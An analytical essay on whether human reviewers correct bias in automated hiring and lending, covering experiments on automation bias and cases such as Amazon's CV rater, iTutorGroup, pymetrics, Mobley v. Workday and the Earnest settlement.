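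Some reviewers do worse than random at choosing which estimates to correct. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* summarises an experiment in which Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova asked 292 students at ETH, a technical university, to predict people's results in a maths test from short profiles. The students could get an estimate from a statistical model or from other people. The two estimates were almost identical for each profile, but the students knew only that both sources were equally good on average. When they had to accept the estimate as it stood, 66% preferred the model, and letting them adjust it raised that share by 7 percentage points. Being able to adjust estimates also made them more confident, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to change an estimate that was far off than one that was nearly right, and they tended to make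 smaller changes to the bad estimates.

A recruiter with relevant expertise and a full CV might do better than a student with a short profile, and Sele and Chugunova expect such differences. Still, if a company lets its staff adjust scores, they may use the software more willingly, and the company may mistake this for better decisions.

Errors are hard to count outside the laboratory. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that proving somebody relied too heavily on a machine requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been, and for many decisions nobody knows. Researchers get around this by controlling the candidates or the recommendations.

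### Equally good candidates and biased advice

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to make a series of hiring decisions. The participants came from an online panel and were not professional recruiters. They read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to pick three candidates for an interview. Two candidates were White men and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men, all four equally qualified. The fifth lacked the qualifications and was included partly to check that participants were paying attention. Anyone who avoided him had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other, and the researchers recorded how often the majority was White.

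The "AI" was simulated. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), this let the researchers set the bias precisely, and real hiring data are almost impossible to get. Each participant first chose without any recommendations. Three more rounds followed in random order, with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations. For the moderate bias the researchers used the rates at which three real language models had favoured White candidates, and for some participants they reversed the direction. These are the results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner or construction manager:

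| Recommendations | How often they favoured White candidates | How often participants chose a White majority |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

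Participants also followed the recommendations in both directions for low-status jobs, such as housekeeper. Some who called the recommendations poor or unimportant still moved towards them.

The 90% means that nine times in ten a participant chose two White candidates and one other, the most lopsided choice available without taking the unqualified man, not that nine in ten of the people chosen were White. Participants also had no merit-based reason to disagree with the software, because everyone it recommended could do the job. Using it to break a tie was sensible within any one round, and each participant saw only one severely biased round, so they had little chance to notice a pattern. The experiment therefore shows how strongly a recommendation can influence a close decision, but not that people would accept a clearly worse candidate. Participants' attention was also uneven, and Wilson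 and colleagues discarded 345 of 2,300 rounds because the participant had picked the unqualified man.

There is only weak evidence that people show less bias after taking an implicit association test, which measures how quickly they link racial groups with high or low status. The university's summary says that bias dropped by 13% when participants took the test first, and suggests that companies could use such tests in training. But Wilson and colleagues describe the 13% as a trend, and none of the individual comparisons behind it was statistically significant.

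### Professionals who knew about the bias

Participants in the American experiment had to work out for themselves that the recommendations were biased, whereas researchers at the European Commission told some of their participants about the bias. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

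The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. To represent work, the applicants added up numbers for five minutes. To represent borrowing, each received 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and decided how much to give back.

The researchers then trained models to predict which applicants would be in the top 30%. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, somewhat less strongly, Germans. Leaving out gender and nationality reduced accuracy from about 92% to 85% for lending, and by nearly as much for hiring. These accuracy figures may be too high, because the researchers had no separate data to test the models on. The generic models were trained on how well applicants had done the task, not on past hiring decisions, so a model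 can discriminate even when its objective is close to what the company wants.

Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times, and earned more if a chosen applicant had solved more sums or returned more money. About a third worked without AI, a third with a fair model and a third with a generic one. The screen showed the model's grade for each characteristic, for example two pluses for a man and two minuses for a woman. The researchers also warned the generic group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

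Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair model that preference disappeared, and with the generic model they discriminated against women. The generic model also led them to discriminate against Italians, while the fair one did not reduce bias over nationality. The warning seems to have made little difference, because people were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), adds that professionals' ratings of their model's fairness did not differ between the two either.

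The professionals who had AI didn't follow either model closely. Even when the model graded one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. They earned no more than the professionals who had no AI, and most would have earned more by always following the recommendation.

The Commission has summarised this result in two ways. The EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", in line with their own discriminatory preferences. Ten months later, the Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) said that they were just as likely to follow the AI whether or not it was programmed to be fair. Both statements fit the data, since people followed both models equally and neither very much. But a bank would worry that its staff trust software too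 little if it read only the first, and might worry that they trust it too much if it read only the second.

Like the first summary, the conference paper concludes that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice, and not automation bias. That goes a little too far, because people who had ignored the generic model would not have switched from favouring women to favouring men. A weak influence can cause such a switch if it always works in the same direction. If a recommendation changes the choice from a woman to a man five times in 100, nobody will notice over 12 decisions, but over 10,000 decisions 500 jobs will go to men instead of women. The claim about discriminatory preferences also needs qualifying, because the professionals' stated preferences affected their choices by about the same amount with the fair model, the generic model or no model.

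### Recruiters who improved on the software

The Jobindex study's results were more favourable to human oversight, and it has the advantage of observing recruiters in their ordinary work. Kaya, who works for Jobindex, and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, the software picked 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The recruiter could go through this list before searching the database or skip straight to searching. Jobindex hid names, photographs and gender from the recruiters. The researchers inferred gender from first names where candidates had not stated it.

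Their measure, conditional demographic parity, divides the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the share of available men they contacted. If recruiters contact 80 of every 10,000 women and 100 of every 10,000 men, the ratio is 0.8, and 1 means parity. The measure is called "conditional" because researchers can restrict it to people who are suitable for the job. The main figures here include everyone whose CV was online, suitable or not.

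Kaya and Bogers calculated the ratio for the candidates whose summary a recruiter viewed, those whose full CV the recruiter opened, and those the recruiter contacted:

| | Recruiter skipped the list | From the recommended list | From searches after seeing the list | List and later searches combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewed | 0.687 | 0.650 | 0.754 | 0.734 |
| Opened | 0.693 | 0.743 | 0.792 | 0.783 |
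| Contacted | 0.813 | 0.791 | 0.876 | 0.854 |

If Jobindex had automatically contacted the top names on the recommended lists that recruiters checked, the ratio would have been 0.710. The recruiters raised it to 0.791 by choosing from the list and to 0.854 by adding candidates they found themselves. The ratio also rose at each stage as recruiters looked at people more closely, which fits the idea that careful attention reduces bias.

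Kaya and Bogers also argue that people and software together do better than people alone, because the ratio was 0.854 when they worked together and 0.813 when recruiters skipped the list. The paper gives this difference as 0.063, which is the gap between 0.876 and 0.813, but the correct figure is 0.041. More seriously, recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, partly according to the industry. If they skipped the list more often for electricians than for secretaries, the two ratios would differ even if the list influenced no one. Comparing the software's top names with the recruiters' choices for the same vacancies avoids this problem. The study is therefore better evidence that recruiters corrected the software than that using it improved their choices.

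The ratio also varied a lot by category. Women were under-represented among the people contacted in about 85% of job categories. In childcare, where women had posted 64% of the CVs, the ratio was still only 0.73.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study compares the reviewer with. People reduced the bias of the software at Jobindex and slightly softened its most extreme recommendations in the American experiment. But in both the American and the European experiments, people who saw biased recommendations made more discriminatory choices than people working alone. A company that already uses a biased system and is considering adding a reviewer needs the comparison with the software alone, while a company deciding whether to buy the system needs the comparison with people working alone.

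The tasks also differed greatly. The Americans chose from five candidates and the European professionals from two, while Jobindex recruiters looked at an average of 106 CVs per vacancy and contacted 23 people. Someone who can only accept or reject the names on a shortlist can't add a good candidate whom the software left out. The Jobindex recruiters could, and the candidates they found by searching after seeing the list were the most balanced of all. But searching can't be the whole explanation, because recruiters who only searched did less well.

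Higher stakes might make people more careful. The Americans received $8.65 whatever they chose, whereas the Jobindex recruiters were doing their jobs. But the European professionals earned a few euros that depended on their choices, and the generic model still swayed them. Good software may make people less careful. Kaya and Bogers cite experiments by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better, a pattern he calls "falling asleep at the wheel".

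None of these studies varied only one of these conditions, so the explanations are tentative. An employer could test the most promising explanation by letting a randomly chosen half of its recruiters search beyond the shortlist.

None of them tested whether reviewers notice a wrong objective, either. Jobindex recruiters can see what share of the people they contact reply positively, but they rarely learn who gets the job. They could bring the ratio of women to men to exactly 1 and still be contacting people who are keen to reply instead of people who would do the work well. The European professionals similarly said in interviews that without feedback they couldn't judge how their decisions had turned out. To find out whether its software predicts the right thing, Jobindex would need employers to report whom they hired and how those people performed, and someone would have to compare those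 reports with the software's scores.

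## Harm and alleged harm in automated hiring

Researchers who test reviewers in an experiment know how biased the software is, often because they set the bias themselves. When a company uses hiring software on real applicants, somebody has to find the fault. In three of the best-known cases, it was found by a company's own engineers, a rejected applicant and a group of academics, respectively, and not by recruiters reviewing applications. In a fourth case, against the software company Workday, the two sides still dispute whether there is a fault.

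### Amazon's star ratings

In 2014, Amazon began building software to read CVs and give each candidate one to five stars. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters article, is based on accounts from five anonymous people familiar with the project. One said managers wanted to feed in 100 CVs, get back the best five and hire those people.

An Amazon team in Edinburgh built 500 models for particular jobs and locations. The models learned to recognise some 50,000 terms from CVs the company had received over ten years. They gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants listed, such as common programming languages. They favoured verbs that appeared more often on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". They also marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs containing the word "women's", as in the name of a women's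 chess club.

By 2015 Amazon knew that its ratings of candidates for software developer and other technical jobs were not neutral between men and women. It edited the models to ignore the terms it had found, but the sources said this did not guarantee that the models would not discriminate in other ways.

Dastin reports that Amazon's models learned from patterns in the CVs people had submitted, most of which came from men, but doesn't specify what the models were trained to predict. The usual explanation is that they copied the choices of Amazon's managers, but a model that looked for CVs resembling those of past applicants would have penalised women even if the managers had always chosen fairly.

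The sources said that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations when searching for candidates but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", though it did not dispute that they had seen the recommendations. Several insiders described the tool's bias and Amazon did not deny it, so the evidence of bias is fairly good, but there is no comparable evidence of harm. No court or regulator examined the tool, and Dastin's article does not identify any woman who lost a job because of it.

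A recruiter looking at the top five names would probably have missed the bias. If 20% of the applicants for a developer job were women, even a fair tool would produce an all-male top five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so one such list would not prove bias. Someone who counted 100 lists and found 70 all male would have good reason to investigate. The word "executed" would not have looked suspicious on any one CV either.

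A recruiter could have seen the tool's other fault much more easily. It often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and its results were close to random. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017, after executives lost hope in the project. The tool was both biased and ineffective, though accounts of the case tend to present bias as the reason Amazon gave it up. A biased tool that found good engineers would have been harder to abandon, because Amazon was hiring fast. Its workforce more than tripled between June 2015 and the time of the article, to 575,700.

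### An age limit in the software

iTutorGroup, a group of three companies, hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2023), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, accused it of programming its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. According to the agency, this rule excluded more than 200 qualified applicants.

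HR Dive reports from the agency's complaint that one applicant discovered the rule by applying twice with different dates of birth. The software immediately rejected her when she gave her real one. About a day later, she applied again with a more recent date of birth and otherwise identical information, and the company offered her an interview. The law firm Akin Gump names the person who brought the charge as Wendy Picus.

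Her second application was a well-designed test of the software, though the false date of birth makes it look like an attempt to game the system. Everything else on the form stayed the same, so her age was the obvious explanation for the different result. An employer that detected the false date and simply rejected her again would have lost the best evidence that its system violated the law.

The EEOC sued in May 2022. The two sides planned to gather evidence in two phases, first on whether the tutors were employees or independent contractors, and then on the applicants the software had rejected, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc*. They settled in August 2023 before reaching the second phase, and a judge approved the agreement the following month. iTutorGroup denied the allegations and no court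 found that the rule existed, but the two applications are strong evidence that it did.

The company paid $365,000, an average of at most $1,825 for each of the 200 or more applicants. It had already stopped hiring tutors in the United States, but agreed not to ask applicants for a date of birth before making a job offer. If it resumes hiring there, it must contact and interview the people the software allegedly rejected because of their age. The EEOC will monitor the company for at least five years.

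Many people described the EEOC's settlement with iTutorGroup as the agency's first over AI. Akin Gump points out that it is unclear whether iTutorGroup used any AI, and an age limit does not require it, since one line of ordinary code can reject applicants above a set age.

Neither the agency nor the Clearinghouse describes anyone at the company reviewing the rejections. A recruiter who read them might have noticed that qualified people were failing, and could have seen their ages. But if the company had chosen the age limit, as the EEOC alleged, a recruiter would have known it as company policy and would have had little reason to object. Managers who want an age limit can also enforce it by hand. Somebody independent of those managers would have found the limit by reading the rules in the software, or by submitting pairs of applications that differed only in the date of birth. Checking the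 totals would also have revealed it, because no woman of 55 or older would have passed.

### One vendor and 156 employers

The pymetrics models had no field for race and no rule against any group. They scored applicants on how they played online games, and the company tried to remove bias from each model before selling it. Outside researchers paid by pymetrics inspected seven of the models and confirmed that the company had constrained them to avoid adverse impact. Pymetrics staff had also published an analysis of applicants' results, which found no gap between groups large enough to attract scrutiny under US guidelines. The company had an interest in that conclusion, but the calculation, which combined all the applications, was correct.

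Bommasani and colleagues repeated the calculation for each position, because US guidelines apply to one job at a time. They counted a position as having adverse impact if it failed the four-fifths test and the difference was statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce one so large.

They left out a position if fewer than 30 of its applicants had stated their race. When researchers test hundreds of positions, some will fail by bad luck, so they also applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%. Without it, 17.6% of positions would have failed for Black applicants and 8.5% for Asian applicants. These are the results with the correction:

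| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate across all positions | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Applications to those positions | 39,986 (25.9% of the group's total) | 115,317 (14.7%) |
| People who applied to at least one of them | 36,921 (30.7%) | 105,118 (18.5%) |
| Extra recommendations if they had passed at the top group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

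If applications for these positions had passed at the top group's rate, about 29 more of every 100 from Black applicants would have passed, and about 25 more of every 100 from Asian applicants.

A small example shows how such gaps can disappear from a combined audit. Two employers use the same vendor, and each receives applications from 100 White and 100 Black people:

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
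|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 60 | 42 | 0.70 |
| Employer B | 50 | 62 | 0.81 |
| Both together | 110 | 104 | 0.95 |

Employer A fails the four-fifths test, Employer B narrowly passes, and the vendor's combined figure looks excellent. But Employer B's decisions do not help the Black applicants whom Employer A turned away. In the real data, combining positions within a broad occupation hid almost as much disparity. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group whose combined figures still fell below four-fifths. The official guidance on New York City's hiring-audit law nevertheless appears to let a vendor merge data from several employers.

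The true number of affected applicants may be higher, because about 60% of applicants gave no information about their race. Each employer decided whether pymetrics could ask applicants about race, although some employers may already have collected that information when people applied.

Adverse impact in a recommendation does not prove illegal discrimination. An employer may be able to defend a selection method that predicts who will do the job well, and Bommasani and colleagues had no data on job performance. They also couldn't tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well.

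### What happened after the recommendation

The records don't show whom employers interviewed or hired after the recommendation, or whether a recruiter opened the applications marked "do not recommend". Bommasani and colleagues assume that employers usually rejected these applicants, but they also cite a study with fewer applications in which candidates ranked in the bottom half were still shortlisted 18% to 31% of the time. Some pymetrics clients saw three colours or five tiers instead of a yes or no, so they may have treated borderline applicants differently from those rated lowest.

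Recruiters might therefore have narrowed the gaps, widened them or left them unchanged. A recruiter who read only the applications that the model recommended could not have narrowed them by finding good people among the rest. One who read every application would still have seen individual scores, not the difference between two groups' pass rates. To see that difference, an employer needed only to count recommendations by race for each position, which takes minutes once the data exist. This count was still needed after the earlier checks by pymetrics, probably because the people who applied for a particular job differed from those on whom pymetrics had tested the model.

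### The same people rejected repeatedly

Employers that share a vendor may all reject the same applicant, a second risk that no single employer can see. If every employer judges applicants in its own way, someone who fails at one may succeed at the next. Pymetrics reused applicants' stored game results between applications. Some applicants were also assessed by the same model twice, because 42 of the models were used for positions at more than one company. An applicant who failed at the first of those companies was certain to fail at the second.

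Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the overall average, about 3% would have been rejected by all four (0.418⁴). This comparison is rough because some positions were much stricter than others. Bommasani and colleagues used each position's own pass rate and still found more people rejected everywhere they applied than independent decisions would produce, whatever the number of applications.

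The most quoted figure, that 4% of people who applied to ten positions failed at all ten, represents about 21 people, because only 522 sent exactly ten applications. The 10% figure for people who sent four applications is much more reliable because more than 35,000 people did so.

To find out whether these applicants could have succeeded elsewhere, the researchers had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 models. All 939 people with usable results passed at least 52 of them. But people apply for only a handful of jobs. When the researchers drew jobs from those that similar applicants had chosen, a person needed 25 applications to bring the chance of failing everywhere below 0.1%, whereas ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

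It is less certain that the shared vendor caused this. Employers who judge applicants separately may still agree about who is weak, and so reject the same people. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, repeated rejection was no more common than chance would predict. But the economists had written the CVs to be equally attractive, which removed the differences in quality that lead separate employers to agree. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of a shared vendor from that of real differences between applicants.

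Merging data from many employers hides adverse impact, but it is the only way to detect repeated rejection. When a company rejects an applicant, neither the recruiter who reads the application nor anyone else there knows that three other companies have rejected the same person. Only the vendor holds all the results, and it has little reason to check them for repeated rejection, since employers pay for its recommendations and rejected applicants pay nothing. The researchers could check because pymetrics gave them the data under an agreement that did not let the company veto their findings. They worry that their results will discourage other vendors from doing the same.

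### Mobley v. Workday

The largest dispute over hiring software in the United States is still undecided. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has a disability, says employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. One rejection arrived at about 1:30 in the morning on a weekend. Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’* quotes him telling the Wall Street Journal that this convinced him he was dealing with a bot. He sued Workday, but not the employers, in February 2023.

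The case concerns three features of the software. One compares the skills on a CV with those in a job advertisement, another grades how well an application fits the job, and the third suggests people from an employer's past applicants. The plaintiffs say that these tools learned from past hiring data and put certain groups at a disadvantage. Workday says that the tools use only qualifications, not protected traits. The plaintiffs argue that other details, such as gaps in employment that may reflect an illness or a disability, can serve as proxies for those traits.

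In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday could be an agent of the employers, acting on their behalf when it helped choose applicants. Federal discrimination law covers agents as well as employers. She also ruled that Workday was not an employment agency and dismissed the claim that it had discriminated on purpose, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. The remaining claims were of disparate impact, which doesn't require intent to discriminate. She did not find that Workday actually was an agent, because at this stage a judge asks whether the plaintiffs would have a case if their allegations were true.

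On 16 May 2025, Lin conditionally certified a group of people with age discrimination claims. Age discrimination law lets a court do this early so that people who may have a claim can hear about the case and decide whether to join. An order of 7 October 2026 confirmed that more than 15,000 people had joined, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026).

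Her third ruling, on 22 June 2026, again went mostly against Workday. She let claims under California's employment law and federal disability law proceed, and dismissed only a claim about Asian American applicants, on procedural grounds, as Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) reports. Workday had argued that California's law should not protect people who lived elsewhere and applied for jobs elsewhere. The judge disagreed because the plaintiffs alleged that the software's scores and rejections originated in the company's Californian operations, according to the law firm Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. She did not approve a class action, although some news reports said she had.

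The plaintiffs asked for that in September, arguing that separate lawsuits would be too complex and expensive to be realistic (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to refuse and to break up the age group as well. If she breaks up the age group, its members could still sue individually. She has scheduled a hearing on both requests for 9 March 2027.

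### Who rejected the applicants

Workday's main defence is that employers make the decisions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes Workday's court filing, which calls the company "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says that two different companies built the three features, that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them, and that recruiters and hiring managers choose whom to reject. It argues that a court would therefore have to examine one job at a time to decide whether Workday had acted as an agent. Workday also told ITPro that it had designed its tools "with human oversight at their core".

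The plaintiffs believe that in many cases no person reviewed the application. According to Duane Morris' account of their motion, they point out that many rejections came soon after the application, often at night or on a weekend. The timing supports their claim but does not prove it. A rejection within minutes at 1:30 in the morning almost certainly came from software, but the software may have been applying a yes-or-no question that the employer chose rather than one of the disputed features. A rejection email sent later may follow a decision that a recruiter made during the day.

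Workday's description of its customers as being in control also leaves open whether recruiters used that control. The manager in the ICO's case study who rejected red-rated candidates at a glance was also in control in this sense. Employers' records could show how often recruiters opened applications with low grades, how long they spent on them and how many of those applicants they interviewed. If recruiters almost never opened these applications or interviewed the people who sent them, their formal authority made little difference to the applicants.

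The plaintiffs' experts also report that the gap in outcomes for Black applicants was more than 18 standard deviations from what would be expected without discrimination, and for women more than 15. Chance is not a plausible explanation for gaps like these, but the number of standard deviations depends on how many people applied as well as how wide the gap is. If a million Black and a million White people had applied and about half had passed, a gap of 18 standard deviations would be 1.3 percentage points. With 10,000 people in each group, it would be about 13 points. Differences in qualifications or in the jobs people applied for could also produce a gap.

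The motion covers both the software's grades and the rejections that followed. A gap in the grades would point to the software, while a gap that appeared only in the rejections could come from the recruiters.

Workday also argues that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. That is a fair challenge to any applicant who assumes the software was responsible, but it doesn't show that the software is unbiased, because most job applications fail with or without it. A useful comparison would show whether Black, female or older applicants did worse, relative to others, at the employers that used the features.

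Workday's other argument concerns age. To belong to the group of 15,000, a person must have been "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" by one of the features, and Workday says there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs had obtained did not include it. If so, nobody has yet measured a disparity for the only claim that thousands of people have joined. But applicants can't see whether an employer had switched a feature on, and Workday and its customers are much better placed to know.

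Whether a reviewer could have prevented the alleged harm depends on which allegation is true. Jill Hughes, a plaintiff, says that some employers told her she did not meet a job's minimum requirements when she did. A recruiter who compared her CV with the requirements could have corrected that in a few minutes. The same recruiter would not notice a small disadvantage spread over millions of applications. To prevent that harm, someone would have to compare the grades of different groups, job by job, before recruiters acted on them.

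The courts may never answer these questions. iTutorGroup settled before either side had to present evidence about its software, and Workday could do the same. In two other recent cases, employers defeated hiring discrimination claims without the court deciding whether they had used AI (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026, *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI*).

### The suit against Eightfold

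Mobley's case concerns how the software treated groups of people. Two job applicants sued the vendor Eightfold in California in January 2026 for a different reason: they want the right to see what it holds about them. Eightfold's software scores how well candidates match a job. The applicants argue that such a score is a consumer report, like a credit report, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law of 1970. If so, applicants would have a right to know about the report, get a copy and dispute mistakes in it. Eightfold disputes the claims, which remain allegations.

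If the applicants win, people could ask for a review of their own case without guessing from the time of an email whether software had scored them. That would help applicants whose records listed the wrong employer or left out a degree. It would help much less when the record was accurate but the score came from a biased model, because the report would contain nothing to correct.

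## Harm and alleged harm in automated credit decisions

American lenders and credit bureaus already have some of the duties that the plaintiffs in the Eightfold case want to extend to hiring software. A lender that refuses an application must give specific reasons, and a credit bureau must investigate when somebody disputes an entry in their file. On paper, a refused borrower therefore has more rights to question the decision than a refused job applicant.

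A bad credit decision can have three causes. Nobody may review the application, a reviewer may have too little time or freedom to do any good, or the rule itself may be at fault, so even a careful reviewer would reach the same bad result. The student lender Earnest, which settled with Massachusetts in July 2025, faced allegations of all three.

### Earnest's overrides and rejection rules

Earnest makes private student loans and refinances existing ones. Its software first applied "knockout rules", which rejected anyone who lacked a required attribute. Models then scored the remaining applicants and recommended whether to lend and at what interest rate. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office set out its allegations against Earnest in its *Assurance of Discontinuance*. Earnest denied them, and because the case was settled, no court will rule on them.

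Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any exception to a model's recommendation. In practice, individual underwriters could change both the decision and the price until 2018. The company gave them a five-page list of factors to consider but no guidance on how to balance them, and it had no set way of recording exceptions. An underwriter could offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm, on the assumption that the career would bring a high income. One such adjustment could move an application across the cut-off, and some applicants with similar finances got different results. In internal messages, staff worried about misapplied adjustments and discussed individual underwriters' biases.

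The law-firm discount may have been good business, but Earnest could not reliably tell, because that would have required a record of each exception and of how the borrower repaid. Hoffman and colleagues could judge hiring managers' exceptions only because the firms they studied had kept equivalent records.

Earnest assessed refinancing applications with a scorecard. People chose its variables and weights based on what they thought would predict default. Until September 2017, one variable was the cohort default rate, the US Department of Education's figure for the average rate of loan defaults at a particular college or university. If 15% of borrowers from one college default, compared with 5% from another, the scorecard marks down everyone from the first college, including the 85% who will repay. An underwriter who opened one of these files would have seen an accurate figure from a government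 source, but the state alleged that the variable penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. The state did not publish the size of the gap.

According to the state, Earnest later built its model for new student loans at least partly to replicate its refinancing decisions. The model thus learned to predict the underwriters' inconsistent choices, much as a hiring model learns whom managers used to pick. Ending the underwriters' discretion in 2018 would not have removed its effects from a model that had learned from their decisions.

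Until 30 June 2023, a simpler knockout rule in the software rejected anyone without at least a green card before they could submit a full application, regardless of whether they could repay. Nobody reviewed these rejections, but a reviewer would have made little difference because the rule was company policy. As with iTutorGroup's alleged age limit, anyone who read the list of rules with the law in mind would have noticed the problem.

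Earnest had a procedure that might have led someone to do so. Its compliance officer was supposed to receive a written certification that each new lending criterion complied with the company's fair-lending policy, but never received one. The state also alleged that Earnest did not test its models for disparate impact. Such testing could have exposed the effect of the cohort default rate.

Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, which the Attorney General may, but need not, use to compensate consumers. It also agreed to stop using the cohort default rate and a variable based on school rank, and to drop the green-card rule. It must test its models and knockout rules every year for unlawful discrimination, and create a team to oversee them. Employees must be able to report concerns about bias without retaliation.

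Underwriters may still exercise judgement, but Earnest has to document their decisions and control their overrides. It must also store each applicant's details, the model's prediction, how the company used that prediction and, for approved loans, whether the borrower fell behind. With those records, Earnest could check whether its underwriters' overrides improve on the model.

The press release *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) attributes the unlawful practices partly to the use of AI. This is a broad use of the term, because people had picked the scorecard's variables by hand and the green-card rule needed only a yes-or-no question. The settlement defines an AI model as any algorithmic tool that Earnest used for automated underwriting decisions.

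### Reasons from a drop-down menu

When Earnest's employees declined an application, they chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times, the menu left out educational variables that the models used, such as the cohort default rate. If the real reason was missing, the employee picked another. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons automatically. When the model failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the software had declined the applicant without being able to see how it had reached its decision.

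A person took part in both procedures but could add only a guess, which could also do harm. An applicant who is told that their debts are too high may spend a year paying them off, even though the college they attended lowered their score. They would also not know to challenge the use of their college.

In 2025, Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined a financial company for not adequately explaining its automated refusals of credit-card applications. The applicants had good credit standing and had asked why they were turned down. The fine does not establish that the refusals were wrong, but without the reasons, the applicants could not tell whether they had anything to correct. European law gives people rights over such automated decisions, and in the SCHUFA case the EU's Court of Justice extended those rights to some credit scores.

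### A fee for every approved loan

Applicants lost money or a loan because of Earnest's alleged faults. In the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP), which the US government set up during the pandemic, the main harm came from approving too many applications, and taxpayers bore it.

The Paycheck Protection Program provided nearly $800 billion in forgivable loans to small businesses between April 2020 and May 2021. Private lenders processed the applications, and the Small Business Administration (SBA), a federal agency, guaranteed the loans. Lenders had to confirm that a business had employees in February 2020, check its payroll figures and verify the borrower's identity, but they did not have to check whether the borrower was creditworthy. The SBA paid them a fee for each loan they made and nothing for an application they refused. Many lenders paid financial-technology firms, or fintechs, a share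 of the fee to do the work.

At first, the fee on a small loan was 5% of the amount. In December 2020, a change in the law set the fee on loans of up to $50,000 at half the amount or $2,500, whichever was less. On a loan of $20,833, the most a person working alone could borrow, the fee rose from $1,042 to $2,500.

Suppose one in five applications for this amount is false, and a $50 check would reveal it. A lender that checks 100 applications spends $5,000 and gives up 20 fees worth $50,000, so with a government guarantee it is $55,000 better off not checking. If the lender had to bear the losses itself, the same checks would prevent losses on 20 loans of $20,833 each, or about $417,000.

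For *We Are Not the Fraud Police* (2022), the US House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis investigated how several fintechs had behaved under these terms. Its staff read more than 83,000 pages of internal documents and spoke to former employees, some of them anonymously. Democrats controlled the subcommittee, and the report repeatedly blames the Trump administration for the fraud. The report also reproduces the companies' own messages and accounts, which are stronger evidence than that judgement.

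Blueacorn, a start-up founded in April 2020 to handle these loans, received more than 1.7 million applications and sent 739,282 of them to lenders for funding in 2021. It earned about $1.08 billion in fees, or roughly $1,460 for each of those loans. It spent $13.7 million on checking eligibility and $8.7 million on preventing fraud, a total of about $13 per application. A marketing firm run by members of Blueacorn's leadership received $666 million.

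Blueacorn did have people review applications. A contractor said supervisors told reviewers to spend less than 30 seconds on each one. On another occasion, a supervisor set a minimum pace of one every two minutes. Blueacorn paid an outside company $3 per application to review 40 an hour. One reviewer complained to the SBA's inspector general that they had submitted at least 300 loans on the first day without any training. The reviewer also said the company offered cash bonuses for submitting as many loans as possible.

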